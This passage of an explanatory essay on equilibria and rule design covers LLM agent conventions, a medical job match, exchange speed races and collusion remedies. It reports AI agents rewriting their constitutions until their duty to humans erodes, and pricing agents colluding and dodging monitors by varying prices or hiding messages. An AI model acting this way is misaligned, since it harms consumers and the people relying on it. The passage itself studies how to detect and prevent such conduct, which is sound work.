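| From one name to an equally good one | 50% | 24% |
| From hare to stag | 75% | 53% |
| From stag to hare | 25% | 4% |

The better equilibrium, in which everyone hunts stag, is much easier to overturn than the one in which everyone hunts hare. A stag hunter gets nothing when it meets a hare hunter, so a few such encounters are enough to make it switch. Hare hunters switch to stag only after a long run of encounters with stag hunters, because they lose nothing by meeting each other.

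### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by 24 copies of a language model. Two agents at a time each picked one of ten letters, and both scored points if their letters matched. Each agent saw its last five encounters but was not told that it belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds. The fourth took longer.

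The populations chose some letters more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. In some versions with only two letters, agents showed no preference at first but developed one after a couple of encounters. With the letters M and Q, for example, agents chose M 85% of the time after one history of two failures. After the same history with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent without a history would not have revealed this bias.

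The bias affects how stable each convention is. Ashery and colleagues call the letter that a population tends to settle on the strong convention and the alternative the weak one. They found that overturning the strong convention takes a larger committed minority. The committed share of the population needed to overturn a convention is called the critical mass. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that it ranged from 2% to 67% in the earlier experiments, depending on the model.

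#### Stability against which alternative

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair in several sets of conventions. In one pair, tested with a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of the population could replace the first convention with the second, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Some conventions gave way to a particular alternative without any committed agents. Since every convention had the same reward, these differences came from how the models responded to their histories. Whether a convention is stable therefore depends on which alternative is competing with it.

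A change can also need much less support if it goes through an intermediate convention. In some cases, a direct change would have taken a majority, but each of two smaller steps took only a minority. Such routes are rare. Fewer than one in ten of the routes with a single intermediate needed less total commitment than the direct change. Because they exist, though, a population that passes a stability test against one alternative may still be unstable. Such routes might also help a population leave a harmful convention, at the risk of leaving it stuck at the intermediate one.

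The committed agents in the experiments by Centola and Ashery stayed until the end, so those experiments do not show whether temporary support would be enough. Flint and colleagues examined this with a model of large populations built from the language models' responses. Where a direct change was possible and a third convention was also available, the committed group could stop early in 66% to 84% of cases. When it stopped too soon, the population did not always return to its original convention. In 3% to 13% of cases, the third convention took over, although nobody was promoting it by then.

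#### Who meets whom

In all of these populations, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, with response patterns taken from four language models. The table shows the median share of randomly placed committed agents needed to overturn the strong convention.

| Model | Anyone can meet anyone | Four fixed partners each |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% |
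| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% |

Fixed partners can make a convention easier to overturn because committed agents are unevenly spread. If 13% of agents are committed, about one agent in twelve has at least two of them among its four partners, and so sees the new convention at least half the time. Llama's populations showed the opposite effect, so this is only a tendency.

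The position of the committed agents in the network matters more consistently. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were spread at random, and 35% when they were the least connected agents. A beneficial change therefore needs the fewest committed agents when it starts at the hubs, and an operator who wants a good convention to last should watch the hubs most closely.

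An operator could try to estimate the tipping point from how a single agent responds. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) shows that this can work, but only with detailed measurements. Agents in the study decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it shared 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. On the same network, the fraction of agents that had to start with a post for it to reach half the population differed by up to a factor of 3.5 between posts. A threshold measured for one message or number of contacts may therefore be badly wrong for another.

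### How a job market lost its clearinghouse and got it back

American doctors who want to specialise in gastroenterology first take a training post called a fellowship. In the 1970s and early 1980s, hospitals competed for fellows by making offers earlier and earlier, and guidelines on dates did not stop them. From 1986 a central match, like the clearinghouse for hospital posts described earlier, filled the fellowships a year before they began.

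This arrangement was an equilibrium because, as long as most programmes and applicants waited for the match, a programme gained little from an early offer, and an applicant who accepted one gave up the chance of something better. But it collapsed after a single shock. In 1996 the profession cut the number of fellowships and lengthened the training by a year. Applications fell by more than the number of posts, so for the first time there were fewer applicants than posts. The match included about 300 posts that year but only 14 by 1999, and in 2000 nobody tried to hold a match.

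In *The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse*, McKinney, Niederle and Roth (2004) reproduced the shock in a laboratory. Participants played employers and applicants of high or low quality, and those who agreed on a match early paid a small penalty. Once a central match was available, most of them waited for it. The researchers then removed two of the four best applicants, leaving three top employers to compete for the other two. Use of the match by top participants fell by 9% when everyone knew about the shortage, but by 30% when only the employers did.

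Employers made more early offers whether or not applicants were informed, but uninformed applicants accepted 55% of the offers made shortly before the match, and informed ones only 32%. This fits what happened in 1996, when programmes could see how few people had applied, while applicants knew only that there were fewer posts. In the laboratory, most participants were using the match again within 15 rounds. The real match had closed by the time conditions settled, so applicants and programmes could not return to it, and a temporary shortage left the market in the worse equilibrium for a decade.

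#### Making it safe to wait

By the mid-2000s, many programmes wanted a match again. Niederle and Roth (2009) report in *The Effects of a Centralized Clearinghouse on Job Placement* that these programmes feared their main competitors would hire the best candidates before the match took place. As in a stag hunt, waiting is worthwhile only if the others wait too.

The profession responded with the *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants*, which allowed applicants who had accepted an early offer to resign it and enter the match, provided they did so before the deadline in early June. Its stated purpose was to make it "unprofitable for program directors to press applicants to accept early offers". A programme that hired early could no longer be sure of keeping its candidate, and the strongest candidates had the most reason to leave. Programmes therefore had less to fear from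 rivals that hired early, and did not have to rely on rivals' promises to wait. American graduate schools already had a similar rule, under which acceptances before 15 April are not binding.

The rule works only if applicants dare to use it. The judges who agreed to postpone hiring law clerks had a harder problem because applicants are very reluctant to turn down a federal judge, as McKinney and colleagues note.

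The gastroenterology match restarted in June 2006 and filled 276 of 283 posts, then 313 of 325 a year later. Niederle, Proctor and Roth (2008), in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match*, surveyed the programmes after the second round. Before the match returned, half had begun interviewing 21 months before the job started, and the date had been getting earlier. After the match returned, the date moved later, to 17 months before the job started. Only 5 of 58 participating programmes had made any offers before the match. Fewer than half of the programmes replied, and those that disliked the match may have been less likely to reply, but the enrolment figures do not depend on the survey.

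The change has lasted. *The 2026 GI fellowship match in 15 numbers*, from Becker's ASC, reports that the match filled 755 of 759 posts in 2026. There were 1.64 applicants for every post, so the match did not face the kind of applicant shortage that broke the first one. The profession introduced this match and the right to resign at the same time, so the separate effect of that right is unknown. In theory, the right matters most during the switch, when programmes are not yet sure that others will wait, and again if another shock renews that doubt.

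### When agents rewrite their own principles

AI agents may revise the instructions they work from more often than hospitals rewrite their objectives. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies whether a good equilibrium can survive such revisions. In its simulation, 100 farms run by a language model grow either barley or hops, and must trade with each other to make beer. Each farm decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round 40 farms close, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to take over the vacant places.

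Each farm follows a written constitution, which potential trading partners can read. After every round it revises the text, and there is also a one in four chance that one principle will be rewritten from scratch. A farm that takes over another passes its constitution on. Chassang started populations with different constitutions and ran each ten times for 100 rounds:

| Initial constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans | Trades completed |
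|---|---|---|---|
| Give half to humans | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who do not commit to giving | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who trade with anyone | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version (explained below) | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

With the first constitution, the farms are in a social dilemma, because a farm that gives less to humans always grows faster. Refusing to trade with such farms changes the game into something closer to a stag hunt, much as the threat of retaliation does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Giving can then be an equilibrium if enough farms enforce it. Giving lasted longer but still eroded, and by the last 20 rounds, populations that had started with any of the first three constitutions were giving humans only about 6%.

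#### Why the good equilibrium is the fragile one

A simplified version of the game explains part of the decline. Suppose enforcers give half their beer to humans and trade only with one another, while selfish farms keep everything. If a share *u* of farms is selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner with probability *u* and invests all its beer. An enforcer finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms therefore grow faster when

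*u* > (1 − *u*) / 2

which is true once more than a third of farms are selfish. Enforcers, by contrast, have to exceed two thirds before they can take over a selfish population.

Each equilibrium can withstand a few deviants. But if farms keep changing at random, the population will eventually cross the tipping point, and fewer farms have to change to tip it from good to bad than from bad to good. Chassang proves that with ten farms and rare random changes, the population is made up entirely of enforcers about 0.2% of the time and is almost always selfish otherwise. The imbalance grows rapidly with the number of farms. Only the selfish equilibrium is what economists call *stochastically stable*, meaning that the population still spends a substantial share of its time there as random changes become very rare.

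This calculation assumes that selfish farms become enforcers as easily as enforcers become selfish. In the simulation the odds were probably worse, because there are far more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. The farms made the duty to humans conditional, merged it with growth targets, or replaced it with notes on which seeds grew best, but they rarely deleted it outright.

#### Enforcing only when it works

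The pragmatic constitution is meant to correct the imbalance. In theory, when pragmatic farms are a large majority, they give to humans and shun selfish partners, and otherwise they behave like selfish farms. They lose nothing when they are few, so selfish farms no longer have an advantage over them. Chassang proves that, under certain conditions, such a population spends at least half its time in the good equilibrium.

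The version in the simulation was milder. Farms gave humans half when their partner was committed to giving and 30% otherwise, and they relaxed their trading rules whenever the average farm had given less than 40% in the previous round. Humans received about a quarter more beer than under the strictest constitution. Giving still declined over time but stayed higher throughout than under the other constitutions. The drawback is that humans receive less when most agents have stopped caring about them.

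Chassang chose high rates of closure and rewriting to keep the simulations short, so the speed of the decline should not be taken literally. The simulations also used only one main model. Enforcement depends on farms being able to read each other's actual principles, which competing companies might not allow.

One cause of the drift seems avoidable. The constitution had room for ten short principles and was also the farm's only memory between rounds, so useful facts about seeds competed for space with the duty to humans. An operator could keep the duties in a separate text that agents can read but not edit. That would stop agents from replacing the duties with other notes, but an agent that ignored the duties would still grow faster unless the others refused to deal with it.

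## Who can change the rules, and why they may not

Somebody has to introduce each structural intervention, and that person or organisation has payoffs too. All the restaurants in a town might be better off if they all charged deposits, but the first to charge one risks losing diners to the rest. Choosing the rules is then also a game, and it can have a harmful equilibrium.

### Why stock exchanges keep the speed race

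In theory, batch auctions would end the race to trade at outdated prices and make trading cheaper for investors, but no major exchange had adopted them when *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reviewed the idea. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) attribute this to how American exchanges make money.

Exchanges earn very little from trading itself. In 2015 the average fee was a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. Any share can trade on any exchange, and an exchange may not execute a trade at a worse price than the best one available elsewhere, so an exchange that raised its fee would lose business. But exchanges also sell speed: fast data feeds, and space for trading firms' computers next to the exchange's own. Only Nasdaq can sell a place next to Nasdaq's computers, so competition does not push that price down. The three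 main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from speed in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Budish and colleagues estimate $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

Suppose the races are worth 100 a year to the winners, and six fast trading firms compete in them on three exchanges. In the model, the exchanges can together collect less than 30 of that 100, because a trading firm can move its business if an exchange charges too much, so suppose each exchange earns 9.

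If only one exchange introduces batch auctions, all trading moves there to avoid the cost of the races. The exchange can then charge for the saving and earn more than 83. Once a second exchange copies it, competition pushes the charge to zero, and nobody pays for speed any more.

| Yearly profit of one exchange | No rival uses batch auctions | A rival uses them |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep continuous trading** | 9 | 0 |
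| **Introduce batch auctions** | More than 83 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma among the exchanges, in which "cooperating" means keeping the race going. Because they can change their rules repeatedly, the threat of imitation can deter them from switching to batch auctions. An exchange that switches gives up 9 a year for good and gets 83 a year only until its rivals catch up. If it values next year's profit at 95% of this year's, it needs a head start of a little over two years to profit from switching. Rivals could probably copy the design much sooner, and nobody can patent batch auctions because the idea is already public.

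The few attempts at reform fit this account. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had little revenue from selling speed to lose, proposed a delay that would have ended speed races on its market. Larger exchanges objected, and in 2018 the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal. Investors have not organised a remedy either, probably because the races cost each of them too little to notice.

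### Entry and regulation

In Budish and colleagues' model, the first exchange to switch would certainly attract traders, so a regulator only has to make going first worthwhile, not force every exchange to switch. It could do this by forbidding imitation for a while, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some drugs that cannot be patented. Budish and colleagues estimate that one or two years might be enough.

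A regulator could also make it cheaper to start an exchange, since a new one has no speed revenue to protect. IEX raised over $100 million before it won approval in 2016. The Texas Stock Exchange, which opened in 2026, raised $275 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Texas Stock Exchange officially operational, launches trading on platform*. But a new exchange may not adopt better rules, because it can also make money by copying the old design and selling speed.

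A new exchange with different rules may also have to defend them in court. In September 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved an options exchange where IEX would use its speed bump. Citadel Securities, a leading high-frequency trading firm and one of the Texas exchange's backers, challenged the decision. Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026) reports that the court rejected all five of Citadel's objections.

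The argument for entry may soon weaken. In the model, a better exchange wins because traders can easily find and use it, which the rule against trading at worse prices helps to ensure. In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing that rule. National Law Review's *The SEC is Through with the Trade-Through Rule* (2026) explains that the rule lets a new exchange with hardly any volume attract trades just by posting the best price. Without it, brokers would still look for good prices but could more easily ignore a small exchange. Lyudvig's *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) reported in October that changes could come in early 2027.

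Some exchanges have added short auctions while keeping continuous trading. On one of Cboe's smaller American exchanges, the volume of these auctions more than doubled in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. It was still only $81.1 million in September of that year. Stock exchanges worldwide trade over $200 trillion a year, or about that much every 13 seconds on average. The shift has gone further in Europe. *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) cites a European regulator's finding that batch auctions gained ground between 2022 and 2025 while continuous trading on public exchanges declined. This is some evidence that markets can improve their own rules, although the races go on wherever trading is continuous.

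### A marketplace that lives on commission

An online marketplace could use its ranking rules to break up high prices, but whether it wants to depends on how it charges sellers. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, when the price rises from the competitive 1.47 to a typical collusive 1.78, sellers sell about 12% fewer items but take in about 6% more money. If the commission does not itself affect prices, a marketplace that keeps a percentage of sales would gain from this increase, while one that charges a fixed fee per item would lose. The percentage-based marketplace would earn most at a price of about 1.73, well above the competitive level.

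Competition between marketplaces could change this, because shoppers may leave an expensive one. But shoppers do not automatically see prices on every marketplace, whereas stock traders see prices on every exchange. A new marketplace also has to attract both sellers and shoppers when it has neither. Budish and colleagues note that platforms for event tickets, food delivery and holiday rentals commonly charge 10% to 30%, so competition among them is evidently much weaker than among stock exchanges.

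A regulator that wanted marketplaces to use better ranking rules could start by changing how they charge sellers. A marketplace that charged a flat fee per item instead of a percentage of the price would have a reason to want more sales instead of higher prices. But a flat fee takes a larger share of the price of cheap goods. A fee of €1 is 2% of a €50 item and 20% of a €5 one.

### Choosing which agent to send

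Users also choose which agents to deploy before those agents meet. The best choice often depends on what others deploy. Asker and colleagues' sellers, for example, earned more with a poor learning rule if their rival had one too. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that a mediator should intervene at this stage. A *mediator* here is anyone who can limit users' choices, attach payments to them or recommend one.

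In their example, two firms negotiate a contract through AI agents. Each firm picks a strong, expensive model or a cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power towards that firm.

| Agents deployed | First firm | Second firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
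| Strong models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

The first row is the only equilibrium. Both firms would do better in the second, but each could then gain by switching to the cheap model. If the platform bans the tool, the firms end up in the third row, which has the highest total of any combination. But the second firm would be slightly worse off, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

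Madmon and Tennenholtz then used results from simulated bargaining between 13 language models. Limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models, except one outdated version, raised the bargainers' total payoff in equilibrium by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to users who complied raised it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original total, so the gain exceeds their cost even if the 30% includes the vouchers themselves.

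These gains depend on the mediator knowing how every pair of models performs. Thirteen models make 169 pairings, since each pair counts separately depending on which model makes the first offer, and one new model adds 27 more. A small mistake can also reverse the result. If the outdated Gemini version stays on the list, a second equilibrium appears that is worse than having no restriction. A platform that sells Gemini models would also profit from such a restriction whether or not it helped the bargainers.

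### Borrowing remedies from human institutions

Authorities have long experience with human cartels. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, but MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) ask whether methods such as fines and leniency would work on AI agents, and identify several obstacles.

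Investigators can often trace a human cartel to particular people and meetings. If two pricing programs keep prices high, it may be impossible to tell which program, or which part of its training, is responsible. A penalty based on price avoids this problem because it can be applied without identifying who is responsible. Idowu and colleagues describe 2024 simulations by Chica and others in which learning programs lost points for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared when the penalty was large. However, the penalty would also apply to a seller that charges more because its costs are higher.

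Leniency for informers is also hard to apply, because a program that has drifted into high prices without any concept of collusion cannot confess to it. It can still cut its price, and a 2023 proposal by Banerjee would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to do so if its rivals then cut their prices in response. Retaliation would no longer deter price cuts, so in theory the guarantor never has to pay. Idowu and colleagues warn that sellers might take turns cutting prices to collect the money. A program that has stopped experimenting might also never discover the guarantee.

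Exclusion works on companies because starting again is expensive. The World Bank, for instance, barred Colas Madagascar from its projects for two years over collusion and fraud. But a developer whose agent loses access to a platform can change 1% of the agent's parameters and send it back under a new name. Requiring a deposit for each identity makes returning costly. Suppose an agent gains 50 by breaking a rule before the platform expels it. If every new identity requires a deposit of 60, which the platform keeps after a violation, the operator loses 10 each time. An honest operator gives up only the interest, which at 5% is 3 a year. The platform could also hold a company responsible for all its agents, whatever their names.

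It is also hard to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation, and agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating. The most practical answer is to decide in advance what each setting requires. Rival bidders, for example, have no need to message one another, while members of a software team do. In unclear cases, auditors can replay an episode with one thing changed, such as a rival's price. If a seller's program still raises its price when the rival's stays low, it is probably responding to costs or demand. If it raises its price only when the rival does, the two prices are linked, but the auditors still have to judge whether the link is harmful, because matching a rival's price cuts also links the prices and may benefit shoppers.

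Finally, agents can adapt to the rule. If a monitor looks for identical prices, programs may learn to vary theirs by a few cents or take turns being cheaper. Fixed thresholds encouraged this in the experiment with fines for language-model firms. Random audits help because agents cannot behave well only when they expect an inspection. A more robust remedy is to make collusion harder to sustain, which reduces the need to detect it. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a cartel member can undercut the others before they can respond, however well the cartel hides its messages.

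### Four possible rule-makers

| | Can observe | Can change | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator of one team** | Its agents' messages, tool use and results | Roles, instructions, shared records | Can replace or stop any of its own agents, but nobody else's |
| **Platform** | What every participant does there, but usually not their code | Fees, ranking, timing, visibility | Fines, suspension and exclusion from the platform |
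| **Standards body** | Public information and what members report | Common formats, identifiers and recommended settings | Very little, unless buyers or governments demand compliance |
| **State** | Whatever it can compel firms to reveal, often late | Laws, licences and the number of competitors | Fines, bans and court orders within its territory |

The operator of a team has the most control, but even it does not see everything. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a supervising agent usually receives a report from each subordinate without the information and reasoning behind it. Checking everything would cancel much of the benefit of delegating. Pierucci and colleagues propose rules that specify who may act, what is observable, which actions carry a penalty, and how to record and review the evidence.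 Such rules help an operator that wants its team to behave well, but they do little for outsiders if the operator profits from the harm.

A platform is often the best placed to act because it can see a whole market and react within seconds. But it may earn more by leaving the rules as they are, as with the exchanges and the marketplace that charges a percentage commission.

Standards bodies are most useful in coordination games, because participants can use a published standard to predict what the others will do. Choosing a common way to identify agents might be such a game, since each platform would benefit more from using it as more of the others adopted it. In a social dilemma, a recommendation doesn't reduce participants' temptation to break it.

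Only a state can impose a rule on a platform that profits from the harm. It can also change the number of competitors. Idowu and colleagues cite research by Bourreau and others on the French mobile market, where three operators had avoided selling cheap plans that would compete with their expensive ones. After a fourth operator entered in 2012, all three launched low-cost brands. But states are slow and often act on one company at a time, as in the RealPage settlement. A state can get around some of these limits by leaving daily monitoring to platforms and changing what they earn.

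### The case against intervening

Rule designers can misjudge the game they are trying to change. Batch auctions make traders wait, and traders cannot be sure that their orders will go through. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), prices become outdated if the interval between auctions is too long, and some of the speed race remains if it is too short. A regulator that prescribed one interval for every share would probably choose the wrong length for many of them.

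Rules can also discourage later improvements. *Competition and Incentives in a Shared Order Book* (2025) models exchanges that share a single list of offers to buy and sell. If one exchange pays market makers to offer better prices, its competitors benefit without paying. Each exchange therefore has less reason to pay for improvements, so a regulator that forced exchanges to share could leave investors with worse prices.

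A rule may burden established firms less than newcomers. If compliance costs €1 million a year, a company with 10 million users pays 10 cents per user, and one with 100,000 users pays €10. Deposits that stop agents from changing their names also weigh more heavily on small operators. Firms can also use regulation against competitors. In an earlier case that Citadel Securities brought over IEX, a judge asked whether Citadel was trying to regulate its way to a market victory, according to Global Trading's *IEX*.

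Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that intervention can do more harm than good. They want better methods for telling when a mediator is needed. But the speed race has lasted for years even though its costs are well known. Waiting for a market to correct itself is therefore also risky when those who could change the rule profit from it.

Mistaken rules can last just as long. The SEC adopted its ban on trading at worse prices in 2005 so that investors would get the best price available. The SEC's current chairman, who voted against the ban, blames it for too many exchanges and a costly, opaque market, but the SEC did not propose repealing it until two decades later. Bloomberg's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* reports that, according to an SEC official, some large orders from individual investors might get worse prices after repeal.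 Regulators could reduce this risk by first trying a new rule on some shares or in some regions, with a fixed end date, so that they can compare results before the whole market depends on it.
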